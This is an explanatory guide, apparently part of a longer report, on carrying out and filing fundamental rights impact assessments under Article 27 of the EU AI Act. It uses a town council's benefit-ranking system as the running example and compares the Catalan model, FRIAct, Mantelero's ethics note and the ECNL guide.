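Croatia's data protection authority, AZOP, planned a workshop to which participants could bring their own AI projects. According to AZOP's *AI workshop* (2025), the organisers would select two or three and apply the template to them. Those assessments would have been useful evidence of how the method works for newcomers, even with a trainer present, but no results appear to have been published.

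## Checking the exported report against the legal duty

The town council now has a dated PDF listing its ratings, measures and remaining risks. Article 27 of the AI Act lists six things an assessment must contain, and a rating isn't one of them. An organisation bound by Article 27 should therefore check its report against that list before treating the work as finished.

### The six required elements

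The first column below summarises Article 27(1) of the AI Act, as published in *Article 27* on the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's help site for the Act. The other columns compare each point with the program.

| Required content | Nearest field in the program | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | Short description; aims and main features | The steps staff take before and after the system produces an output |
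| (b) The period and frequency of use | None in Section A | Start date, end or review date, and how often the system runs |
| (c) The categories of people and groups its use is likely to affect | People affected | Nothing, if the answer names specific groups |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the provider's information | Rights chosen, four ratings and the reasons for them | The group at risk in each case, and the relevant part of the provider's instructions |
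| (e) How the deployer implements human oversight, according to the instructions for use | None in Section A, though it can appear among the measures | Who oversees the system, what they can overrule, and who can stop it |
| (f) What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | Measures for each right; people responsible | The response to a harm that has already happened, and how people can complain |

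Point (f) is easy to misread because the program has a field for measures that lower a risk, while the law requires the organisation to say what it will do once the harm has occurred. For example, retraining the model without the neighbourhood lowers the risk of a wrong rank but doesn't help a family whose electricity is already off because of one.

Point (d) needs some rearranging because the program sorts risks by right, whereas Article 27 ties them to groups of people. The council's entry on non-discrimination already names applicants from the two neighbourhoods, but its entry on social assistance should also name those most at risk, such as elderly people who live alone.

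Point (d) refers to the information that Article 13 requires the provider to supply, including the system's accuracy and known risks. The provider's duty starts on the same date as the deployer's duty to assess, so a council that does its assessment earlier should ask for this information in the contract.

The council could fill the three largest gaps with entries like these:

| Point | Entry |
|---|---|
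| (b) Period and frequency | The council uses the system from 1 March 2028 until the contract ends on 28 February 2031. The system scores each new application once, about 2,000 times a year. |
| (e) Human oversight | Two trained caseworkers can change any rank. The head of social services can stop the system and return to sorting by disconnection date. The supplier's instructions warn that scores are unreliable when income data are missing, so caseworkers read those applications without the score. |
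| (f) Response to harm | If a wrong rank has delayed aid, the council pays from its reserve within five working days and looks for other applications with the same error. Applicants can complain online, by phone or at any office. The head of social services reports all complaints and corrections to the council every quarter. |

If these entries are added only to the exported Word file, the next export will not include them, so it is better to type them into the program. The period and frequency can go in the system description, and the other two entries can go among the measures.

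In some member states, the duty may go beyond the six points. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal analysis of Article 27, treats the duty as a minimum standard that member states may exceed, unlike the duties of providers, which are fully harmonised. On that reading, Spain could require its public bodies to do more, such as publish every assessment.

### Notifying the authority

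Once the assessment is complete, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and send it the completed official template. The authority is the national body that checks whether AI systems comply with the Act. Article 27(3) doesn't set a deadline in days or require the deployer to wait for a reply. The assessment must be done before the system is first used, so it makes sense to notify the authority before then too.

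The deployer may be exempt from notifying only in the situation described in Article 46(1), and it still has to make the assessment. For exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health, an authority can allow the use of a high-risk system for a limited time before the provider has finished the required conformity checks. The council can't use this exemption merely because its applicants need help urgently, since the authority must first have authorised the system.

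Each member state designates its own authorities. In a draft law of March 2025, the Spanish government proposed its AI supervision agency, AESIA, for most high-risk systems and the Bank of Spain for credit scoring. Drafts can change, so a Catalan deployer should confirm the recipient before filing. The section on governance in Spain in the Gobierno de España's November 2026 handbook is a good place to start. APDCAT is not the recipient merely because it supervises data protection in Catalonia or published the program.

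Buying a system from a large AI company doesn't normally change which authority receives the notification. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of some systems built on general-purpose models when the same company or group develops both the model and the system. Its supervision covers deployers only if they belong to that group. According to recital 31, other deployers stay under national supervision, so a council using such a system would still notify the Spanish authority.

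After notification, other bodies may also read the assessment. Under Recital 36, bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority for information and documents, and the authority should respond without undue delay. These bodies also keep any power they have to ask the deployer directly. The council should therefore explain local facts that an official elsewhere wouldn't know, such as why the fund runs out before December.

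When public authorities register their use of a high-risk system in the EU database, Annex VIII of the Act also requires them to include a summary of the assessment's findings. The Catalan model has no overall score, so the council's summary should give the main risk and remaining impact for each right.

### Updating an assessment or reusing one

Once a system is in use, the deployer must update the assessment if it considers that any of the six elements has changed or is out of date. Some of these changes would not change the ratings. If the council extends its contract by a year, the period of use in point (b) is wrong even though every risk is the same. If one of the two caseworkers who oversee the system leaves and nobody takes over, point (e) is wrong too.

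Article 27 requires the deployer to notify the authority when the assessment is complete and to update the assessment when the facts change, but it doesn't expressly require another notification after an update. Sending the revised template is safer, particularly if a risk has increased, because the authority would otherwise hold an outdated version.

Article 27(2) doesn't define the "similar cases" in which a deployer may reuse an assessment. A practical test is to check which of the six points are still true. For a second social services office with the same rules and similar applicants, the council would mainly have to revise the number of people affected and the names of those responsible.

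A neighbouring town that buys the same product has a weaker case for relying on the council's assessment. The provision doesn't specify who must have made the earlier assessment, but the town's neighbourhoods, fund and caseworkers are different, so little beyond the description of the model would carry over. The council's test method might be more useful to the town than its ratings.

An assessment by the provider has similar limits. The provider can report how often its model makes mistakes and for which groups, which helps with point (d). It can't know when the council will use the system, which caseworkers will oversee it or where applicants can complain. The council has to supply that information, and it should check that the provider tested the same version on people like its applicants.

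### The Commission's draft questionnaire

The European Commission published its draft questionnaire on 16 November 2026. The AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The questions follow Article 27(1), so a report with entries under points (a) to (f) should be fairly easy to transfer to it. The accompanying draft notice also covers when to do the assessment and how the deployer's duty relates to the provider's.

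The draft is not yet binding. Anyone can comment on it until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also plans to test it with deployers that will be under the duty, which had until 4 December 2026 to express interest. Participants will try the draft on one of their own systems. If too many deployers apply, the AI Office will choose a balanced mix of uses, sizes and countries.

ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had asked for guidance on making the assessments and "meaningful public consultation" on the template. The Commission has now provided some of both, but only deployers can take part in the practical test. They can tell the Commission whether the form is clear and how long it takes, but a caseworker is less likely than a rejected applicant to notice that a question misses a common harm. Organisations that represent the people affected will have to point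 out such gaps in the written consultation.

Article 27(3) requires deployers to submit "the filled-out template", so they can't submit the report from APDCAT's program instead. Neither the Commission nor APDCAT appears to have announced a way to import the program's project files into the planned online version of the template, so deployers will probably have to enter their answers again.

If the report already covers the six points, most of the work will be copying. The council could prepare a Word document with the headings (a) to (f), paste in the relevant text from the exported report, and keep each rating beside its risk. It shouldn't shorten an answer to "see attached report" unless the final template allows attachments, because the amended Article 27 expressly lets deployers cross-refer only to a DPIA.

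The Commission published Mantelero's ethics note for researchers in May 2026, which could cause confusion, but the note's legal notice says it isn't official EU guidance. Completing an assessment based on the note is not the same as filling in the Article 27 template.

### What a DPIA can contribute

Deployers that must carry out a FRIA will usually need a DPIA as well. Pandit and Rintamäki (2024), in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, counted 25 high-risk conditions in Annex III of the AI Act. They had found in earlier work that 22 of these require a DPIA and the other three may require one, depending on the circumstances.

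The original Article 27(4) said that the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA, without explaining how. Under the new wording, if the DPIA already meets one of the obligations in Article 27, the deployer may refer to the relevant section or copy the relevant parts into the FRIA. The official template must allow for this. The AI Act Service Desk's page shows the old wording of paragraphs 4 and 5, but the new wording is in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy.

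The new rule saves writing only for obligations that the DPIA already meets, and it doesn't exempt anyone from the FRIA. For example, the council could refer to its DPIA for the types of data in the ranking system, but it would still have to explain what happens to a household ranked too low.

Pandit and Rintamäki compared the two assessments by using the legislation and guidance to list the information each one needs. For a DPIA, they found 18 kinds of information to collect before the risk analysis. For each risk, they added its sources, the threats that could lead to it, its likelihood and severity, and its effects on people's rights. The first column below groups some of the 18 kinds, and the other columns apply them to the town council.

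| Information in the DPIA | Use in the FRIA | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes and processing operations | Helps with (a) | What caseworkers do with the ranking |
| Data subjects, including vulnerable people | Helps with (c) | People affected who aren't in the data, such as a lodger whose electricity is cut off along with the applicant's |
| Duration of processing and storage | Helps a little with (b) | How long and how often the council uses the system, which may differ from how long it keeps the data |
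| Profiling, scoring and automation | Helps with (a) and (d) | How a low score affects the chance of getting aid |
| Accuracy and completeness of the data | Helps with (d) | Whether wrong rankings are more common in some groups |
| Technical and organisational measures | Helps with (e) and (f) | Who corrects a wrong rank, and how the household gets its money |

Their list for the FRIA starts with the system's intended purposes, the people and organisations involved, and the data. It goes into more detail than a typical description of data subjects by covering whether people interact with the system actively or passively, whether they know about it, and whether they or the staff can check or change its outputs. In the council's case, applicants are passive and can't change the ranking, though caseworkers can. Many applicants might not know that the system ranks them.

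These lists are Pandit and Rintamäki's interpretation. The Act doesn't define "affected" or explain how to describe a deployer's processes, so they worked out what to include from the Act's other articles. They also wrote before the 2026 amendment. The lists can help an organisation find gaps, but it can't assume an authority would ask for the same items.

A DPIA also leaves out more if the organisation approached it narrowly. Pandit and Rintamäki read the GDPR's phrase "rights and freedoms" as covering all fundamental rights. A DPIA based on that reading might already discuss discrimination in the council's ranking, while one that deals mainly with data leaks and passwords would contribute very little to point (d).

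**The combined template and the separate application**

Organisations using the combined template from DPD en xarxa describe the data, processing operations, AI system and actors once, then work out whether they need a DPIA, a FRIA or both. The council would save time on the description, but it would still have to do two risk analyses.

The two analyses use different scales. For data security, the organisation combines impact and probability to estimate the initial risk, chooses security controls, and then estimates the residual risk. For fundamental rights, it uses the four indicators of the Catalan model, so "high" in one part can't be compared directly with "high" in the other. If the council copies a data security rating into its FRIA, it should rate data protection again using the four indicators.

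In APDCAT's separate DPIA application, users describe the processing, the legal basis, the people and organisations involved, transfers to third parties, and any use of children's or other sensitive data. They also identify threats to people, rate the risk from low to very high, and record the safeguards that let people exercise data protection rights such as access and rectification.

The application includes a catalogue of security measures from the 2022 version of Spain's National Security Framework, which is mandatory for public administrations. Those measures could help the council protect applicants' health information from theft, but they are much less useful against a biased ranking.

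When APDCAT announced the renewed application, DPD en xarxa was still working on combining the Catalan model with the DPIA. The combined template joins the two in one document, but users of the two applications will probably have to copy information between them. It helps to finish the DPIA's description first and use the same system version and number of people in both. If the DPIA covers 2,000 applicants and the FRIA only 1,500, a reviewer will wonder whether they describe the same system.

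**Testing for bias with sensitive data**

The council may want data on ethnic origin to check whether the system treats some applicants unfairly. The GDPR gives such data special protection, but a new provision in the AI Act, Article 4a, exceptionally allows deployers of high-risk systems to process it. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect or correct certain biases, including those likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

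To meet the conditions, the council would have to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It would have to restrict access, use measures such as pseudonymisation, and delete the data once it had corrected the bias or the storage period had ended, whichever came first. It couldn't pass the data to other parties, so its supplier couldn't run the test on its own copy.

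The council would also have to explain in its GDPR records of processing why it needed the data. It could then refer to its DPIA for the safeguards and report the test results under point (d) of the FRIA. Article 4a permits this kind of test but doesn't require it.

### What a completed report does not prove

A completed report doesn't prove that the system is lawful. The council can fill in all six points and still lack a legal basis for processing health information, or discriminate by using neighbourhood as a factor. It also has other duties as a deployer. Under Article 26(11), for example, it must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and sending a report to an authority doesn't fulfil that duty.

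The report also doesn't show that the provider has met its own duties. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) analyses the Act as product safety law, with the FRIA alongside the provider's conformity assessment. In that assessment, the provider has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The deployer uses information from the provider in the FRIA, but completing the form doesn't verify that information.

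If the supplier reports a 2% error rate measured on applications from another town, the council could copy the figure accurately and still badly underestimate its own risk. The council should ask for the declaration of conformity, the instructions for use and the test results for the version it is buying. It should then file them with the report and test the system on its own applications.

Finally, after notifying the market surveillance authority, the council can't treat its silence as permission. Under the GDPR, if a DPIA shows that the processing would still pose a high risk after the planned measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before starting, and that authority can stop the processing. Article 27 of the AI Act has no equivalent step. Under Article 26(12), the council must also cooperate if the market surveillance authority later takes action over the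 system.

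## Other assessment methods and evidence from practice

Article 27 lists what an assessment must contain but leaves the method open, so the town council could have used something other than the Catalan model. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) proposes FRIAct, which gives each right a numerical score. In December 2025, ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a guide aimed mainly at public authorities. Mantelero, who led the work on the Catalan model, wrote an ethics note for researchers seeking EU funding, which the European Commission's research department published in May 2026.

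| | Catalan model | FRIAct | Ethics note | ECNL and Danish Institute guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | A mixed team, often led by the data protection officer | Legal, technical and ethics specialists | Researchers, with ethics reviewers checking | A team with human rights expertise |
| How it rates risk | Four indicators with four levels each | A questionnaire, plus ratings from 1 to 10 for each right | The same four indicators and four levels | Severity and likelihood, worked out through scenarios |
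| Numerical score | No | Yes, up to 100 for each right | No | None in ECNL's outline |
| Affected people | Optional | No separate phase for them | A section on their role | Consulted throughout |
| Output | A label for each right, before and after measures | A score for each right that means pass, mitigate or stop | A label for each right, for the ethics review | A decision on deployment and a public summary |

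All four methods rely on specialists. Mantelero stressed the importance of expert assessment at a meeting held by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) in October 2024, according to DigiMed's *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI* (2025). Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute, quoted by ECNL, adds that the team needs a mandate to advise against using the system, and that someone at the top of the organisation should be accountable for the assessment. Expertise alone provides neither, so a data protection officer who fills in the Catalan program may conclude that a system is unsafe but have no say in whether the council buys it.

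### How FRIAct calculates a score

FRIAct starts with a questionnaire. The organisation describes the system in its own words, then chooses from fixed answers that carry risk levels from 1 to 10. The average for each section counts towards an overall average, the Questionnaire Risk Indicator (QRI). Some answers stop the assessment immediately, for example if nobody can override the system's decisions.

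The organisation then fills in a matrix. MediaLaws' *Pre-Deployment Matrix*, the blank form, has a row for each of the Charter's 50 rights. For every right that the system may affect, the organisation gives a number from 1 to 10 for intensity (how bad the worst outcome would be), effort of remediation, and likelihood. After launch it adds robustness, which is 10 minus the system's performance out of 10, so an accuracy of 80% gives a 2. The calculation is as follows:

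- Severity = (intensity + effort) ÷ 2
- Probability of occurrence = likelihood before launch, and (likelihood + robustness) ÷ 2 afterwards
- Impact significance = severity × probability of occurrence
- FRIAct score = 0.3 × QRI (as a percentage) + 0.7 × impact significance

A system passes if the score is below 50. From 50 to 75, the organisation must first reduce or monitor the risk, and at 75 or above it can't go ahead as planned. Cosentini and colleagues call the 30/70 weights "arbitrary" and say the thresholds are equally open to revision. MediaLaws' *FRIAct*, the tool's page on a media law website, links to separate online versions for use before and after deployment.

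### The LoanLens credit case

Cosentini and colleagues tried the method on LoanLens, a fictitious system for a bank. A machine-learning model gives each loan applicant a credit score. Bank staff see the score through a chatbot, which can also search the applicant's documents. Staff make the final decision and can override the score if they explain why. An employee of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo helped design the case.

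The questionnaire gave a QRI of 3.1 out of 10, or 31%. For human dignity, the team chose 10 for intensity, 2 for effort and 1 for likelihood. Severity and impact significance are therefore both 6, and the score is 0.3 × 31 + 0.7 × 6 = 13.5. The team rated nine rights this way.

| Rights | Intensity | Score before launch | Score after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity; freedom to conduct a business; property; integration of persons with disabilities; access to services of general economic interest | 10 | 13.5 | 18.6 |
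| Family and professional life | 8 | 12.8 | 17.03 |
| Rights of the elderly | 7 | 12.45 | 17.03 |
| Liberty and security; right to marry and found a family | 6 | 12.1 | 16.5 |

Every score is far below 50, so LoanLens passes. The team made one error, entering 6.75 instead of 7.5 (a severity of 5 times a probability of 1.5) for family and professional life after launch. The correct score is 17.55, which doesn't change the outcome.

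The choice of rights matters more than this slip. The team scored nine rights but left out non-discrimination, even though it had identified women, foreigners and people with disabilities as groups that a biased system might harm. It also didn't score data protection, although the system reads applicants' transactions and documents.

The scores are low because the team expected bank staff to catch and correct errors, and so gave every right a 2 for effort and a 1 for likelihood. A likelihood of 1 means that harm "would occur only under exceptional conditions". But the credit model needs only 80% accuracy to go into use, so it could be wrong one time in five. Some of those errors would favour the applicant, and staff might catch others, but a fictitious case can't show how many.

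FRIAct defines effort of remediation from the organisation's side too, as the resources and coordination the organisation needs to correct an error. A manager can reverse a refusal in minutes, but the applicant may already have lost the house. The cancer and ATENEA teams made the mistake of measuring effort this way when they used the Catalan model, whereas FRIAct makes it part of the definition.

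Raising the likelihood of harm to dignity from 1 to 10, "almost certain", with everything else unchanged, shows how much the assumptions matter. Before launch, the score would be 51.3, just enough to require action. After launch, it would be 37.5, and the system would pass even if the bank were almost certain to cause harm of the greatest intensity. It would pass because low effort lowers severity from 10 to 6 and good accuracy lowers probability from 10 to 6.

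The weights don't work quite as intended either. Cosentini and colleagues gave the matrix 70% of the weight because it deals with individual rights. But in the LoanLens case, the matrix values are so low that the questionnaire contributes 9.3 of the 13.5 points for dignity. It adds the same 9.3 points to every right's score, which is why the nine scores are so close together.

The Catalan model also lets a low rating offset a high one within the same right, but its result is only a label such as "medium". The score "13.5" comes from multiplying judgements that have an order but no unit, so it looks like a measurement but isn't one. The formula also leaves out exposure, which Cosentini and colleagues mention in their introduction, so harm to 50 applicants and harm to 50,000 get the same score. FRIAct's predecessor included the share of people affected. As Simón Castellano describes it, that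 method also divides the population into groups with similar risks and scores each one separately, which would keep the total from hiding harm to a small minority.

FRIAct has some features that the Catalan model lacks. It fixes the thresholds and the answers that stop an assessment in advance, so a team can't decide what is acceptable after seeing its own result. The organisation also repeats the assessment at least every 12 to 18 months, using the system's actual performance. The town council could adopt both practices without the formula. For instance, it could write down before the trial what share of wrong ranks would end the project.

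### The same four levels for researchers

Mantelero's ethics note is much closer to the Catalan model. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that researchers rate each right on a four-level scale, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. The four factors behind each rating match the Catalan model's probability, exposure, gravity and effort.

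The main change is in who uses the method and who reads the result. The note is for applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, whose AI projects go through an ethics review. Researchers fill in a template, and reviewers use a separate checklist, which requires them to request an assessment if a proposal lacks one. Someone outside the project will therefore read the ratings and can question them, whereas a council using the Catalan program has to find such a reader itself.

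The note also offers more help with choosing rights. One annex gives examples of how AI can affect rights under 35 articles of the Charter, and another works through a case step by step. The examples for Article 38, on consumer protection, include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. A bank that read them would at least consider that article, which is also missing from the LoanLens assessment.

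The note came out 16 months after the Catalan model, but according to a footnote, the websites it cites were accessed between January and May 2024, before APDCAT published the model and its four cases. The note may therefore not be an improved version of the model, and the two may simply share Mantelero's earlier work. The note cites only the original AI Act, so readers need a newer source to check who must carry out an assessment and from when.

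Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act, but the note isn't official guidance on Article 27. It also can't be used to predict the result of an ethics review, because reviewers may assess similar projects differently.

### How far the checklist warning applies

ECNL and the Danish Institute want an assessment to inform the decision to use a system, "not merely justify them after the fact". Their process has five phases:

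1. Plan the assessment: who will do it, whom they will consult, what resources they need, and which system and use they will examine.
2. Identify risks through scenarios, assess their severity and likelihood, and choose measures.
3. Decide whether to use the system, given the remaining risk and whether it is proportionate, and publish a summary.
4. Monitor the effects, check whether the measures work and update the assessment.
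5. Consult affected people or their representatives, experts and civil society. This runs through all the other phases.

APDCAT's program mainly supports the second phase and part of the first. An organisation could complete every form without deciding whether it should use the system, or whether a method without AI would be enough. ECNL counts a missing discussion of alternatives as a sign of a weak assessment, along with reassuring conclusions without evidence and generic measures such as staff training. The published assessment of the vacancy tool contains the last two.

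ECNL's warning therefore applies to the program, but mainly to how people use it. The user has to describe the system, judge four indicators and give reasons, so the program isn't strictly a checklist. A hurried user can still write one vague sentence in each field and choose "low" throughout. The exported report will still look tidy, which makes a busy manager less likely to notice the poor answers.

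There is also a good case for fixed forms. A form that lists every right in the Charter makes it harder to overlook one. Using the same fields every time also lets readers quickly find the reason for a rating and compare reports from year to year. The guide evidently reflects these advantages, because it includes its own questionnaire template, to which AlgorithmWatch and the researcher Michele Loi contributed extensively.

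Simón Castellano warns that organisations can make the assessment so complex that nobody can carry it out, or so simple that it becomes a formality. He thinks it unrealistic to expect every public body to invent its own method, so he recommends basic templates that each body adapts to its situation and supplements with expert analysis. Such forms are least harmful when the people filling them in know that someone will read their reasons and may reject them.

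Outsiders are more likely to read a public body's assessment than a bank's. Public authorities have to publish a summary of the results in the EU's database, but ECNL points out that banks and insurers don't. Entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public part of the database. In most European countries, people can also request documents from public authorities, subject to exceptions. The town council should therefore write its report assuming that a rejected applicant or a journalist may read it.

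### What providers and deployers know about rights

FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2025, provides the best evidence of how organisations assess AI in practice. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA's researchers held 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, and focused on uses of AI in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The researchers also spoke to 18 members of the public in focus groups and interviews.

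None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks, and some tested for bias. Compared with FRA's similar research in 2020, more of them knew that AI can discriminate, but this didn't necessarily lead to better assessments or measures.

Interviewees often overlooked the rights closest to their own work. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, nobody in employment mentioned the freedom to choose an occupation, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence or the right of defence.

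Interviewees had different ideas of what counts as a measure against these risks, and they had few tested examples to follow. Many relied heavily on human oversight. FRA warns that this can't be the only safeguard, because people tend to trust a system's output too much and may be biased themselves. The warning also applies to the LoanLens case, where human oversight is the reason for both of the ratings that keep the scores low.

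The sample is too small to show how common any of this is across the EU. The interviews also took place before Article 27 applied and before any official template existed, so some organisations may have improved since. But several interviewees said they needed templates or training, which suggests demand for a tool like APDCAT's. Such a tool can help with some of the problems FRA found, but it can't fully solve them.

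| What FRA found | How a program could help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| People overlook rights | It can display the whole Charter, with examples for each sector | Judging whether the system affects a right |
| Nobody assesses rights in a structured way | It can put the work in order and keep a record | Getting managers to act on the result |
| There are few tested measures | It can have a field for test results | Carrying out the test |
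| Organisations rely on human oversight | It can prompt for how often staff overrule the system | Staff who have the time and confidence to disagree |

The dropout case illustrates the first row. Unlike FRA's interviewees, the university team considered the right to education, but it set that right aside because of a disputed interpretation. A list can bring a right to people's attention, but they still need legal knowledge to assess it.

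FRA recommends that official guidance always cover privacy and data protection, equality and non-discrimination, and access to effective remedies, and that it include practical examples for each high-risk area. Users of the Catalan program can already cover those rights by rating each one or recording why it doesn't apply. No program can provide independent oversight by bodies with enough money, staff and expertise in fundamental rights, and FRA concludes that self-assessment works only alongside such oversight.

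### Whether assessors agree and decisions change

No study published in 2026 appears to have tested whether separate teams give the same system similar ratings, or whether assessments change what organisations do. FRA has some indirect evidence on the first question, since its interviewees sometimes disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk. "High-risk" is a legal classification with written criteria, so ratings such as "serious" or "significant" may well vary at least as much.

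The most useful work on decisions so far is Simón Castellano's 2025 article in the *Revista Catalana de Dret Públic* (RCDP), a Catalan public law journal. It compares the Catalan model with the Dutch government's AI Impact Assessment 2.0 and with draft guidelines from AgID, Italy's digital agency.

The Dutch method, from December 2024, starts with whether the organisation should use AI at all, then turns to design, technical reliability and monitoring. At each stage, the responsible body decides whether to continue, add safeguards or stop, and records its reasons. If a serious violation of rights remains likely despite the safeguards, the body should not use the system. The method also covers sustainability and other social effects, and its chapter on fundamental rights is short.

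The Italian draft, which has 119 pages plus annexes, recommends combining the data protection and fundamental rights assessments in a single file and linking them to purchasing, so that the results arrive while the organisation can still change the contract. A single file avoids duplicate work, but Mantelero's ethics note, as Rijo reports, finds that assessors who look at other rights within a DPIA tend to justify their conclusions in data protection terms. A combined file should therefore still have a separate analysis for each right.

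Simón Castellano concludes that the Catalan model has the most detailed legal analysis and the clearest record of how an organisation weighed rights and measures. He prefers the Dutch method for its reasoned decisions at each stage and the Italian one for fitting assessments into administrative routines. For public bodies with few resources, he recommends combining the Catalan risk matrix, the Dutch decision points and the Italian method's integration with purchasing.

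This comparison is based on documents, and nobody seems to have tried combining the Catalan and Dutch methods. A clear record also depends on users writing down their reasons, and several published Catalan cases give none for their second ratings. But the Dutch decision points would fill a gap in the Catalan model, which has an organisation work out the residual risk without specifying who must then decide, or by when. Simón Castellano suggests that an internal committee could make recommendations that bind managers. He also suggests that public bodies shouldn't award a contract until the provider has made an assessment, though he stresses that this can't replace the deployer's own.

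### Which method suits which deployer

The Catalan program is a sensible choice for a small public body with one or two AI systems. It is free, it doesn't require a statistician, and its labels are easy to explain to elected councillors. The organisation still needs advice on which rights to assess and should ask someone outside the project to read the result.

If people could lose their home, their liberty or their right to asylum because of a system, the ECNL and Danish Institute guide is a better starting point. It involves affected people throughout and allows for a decision not to deploy, which justifies the extra time. The deployer can still use the four Catalan indicators for the second-phase ratings. A large authority that buys many systems would gain more from the Dutch decision points and the Italian link to purchasing, because its main difficulty is ensuring that every project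 stops for an assessment at the right time.

Banks and insurers have thousands of past decisions and staff who can measure errors, so FRIAct's regular reviews with real performance data suit them. They shouldn't rely on the score to approve a system. A bank would learn more by considering the Catalan tool's label alongside its own refusal and error rates for different groups. Its assessment should cover non-discrimination, data protection and consumer protection from the start.

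Researchers applying for Horizon Europe funding should use the ethics note, since their reviewers have the matching checklist. A hospital or council that later puts the system into use will have its own patients or residents to consider and may need a new assessment under Article 27.

Deployers that are legally required to carry out an assessment will also have to complete the European Commission's final questionnaire, whichever method they choose. This favours methods that produce written reasons, because a deployer can reuse an explanation of who might be harmed and how when completing the questionnaire. A score of 13.5 would not cover any of the six points in Article 27. For the town council, the best combination is to use the Catalan program for the ratings, interview former applicants before settling those ratings, and hold a recorded vote on whether to go ahead before signing the contract.
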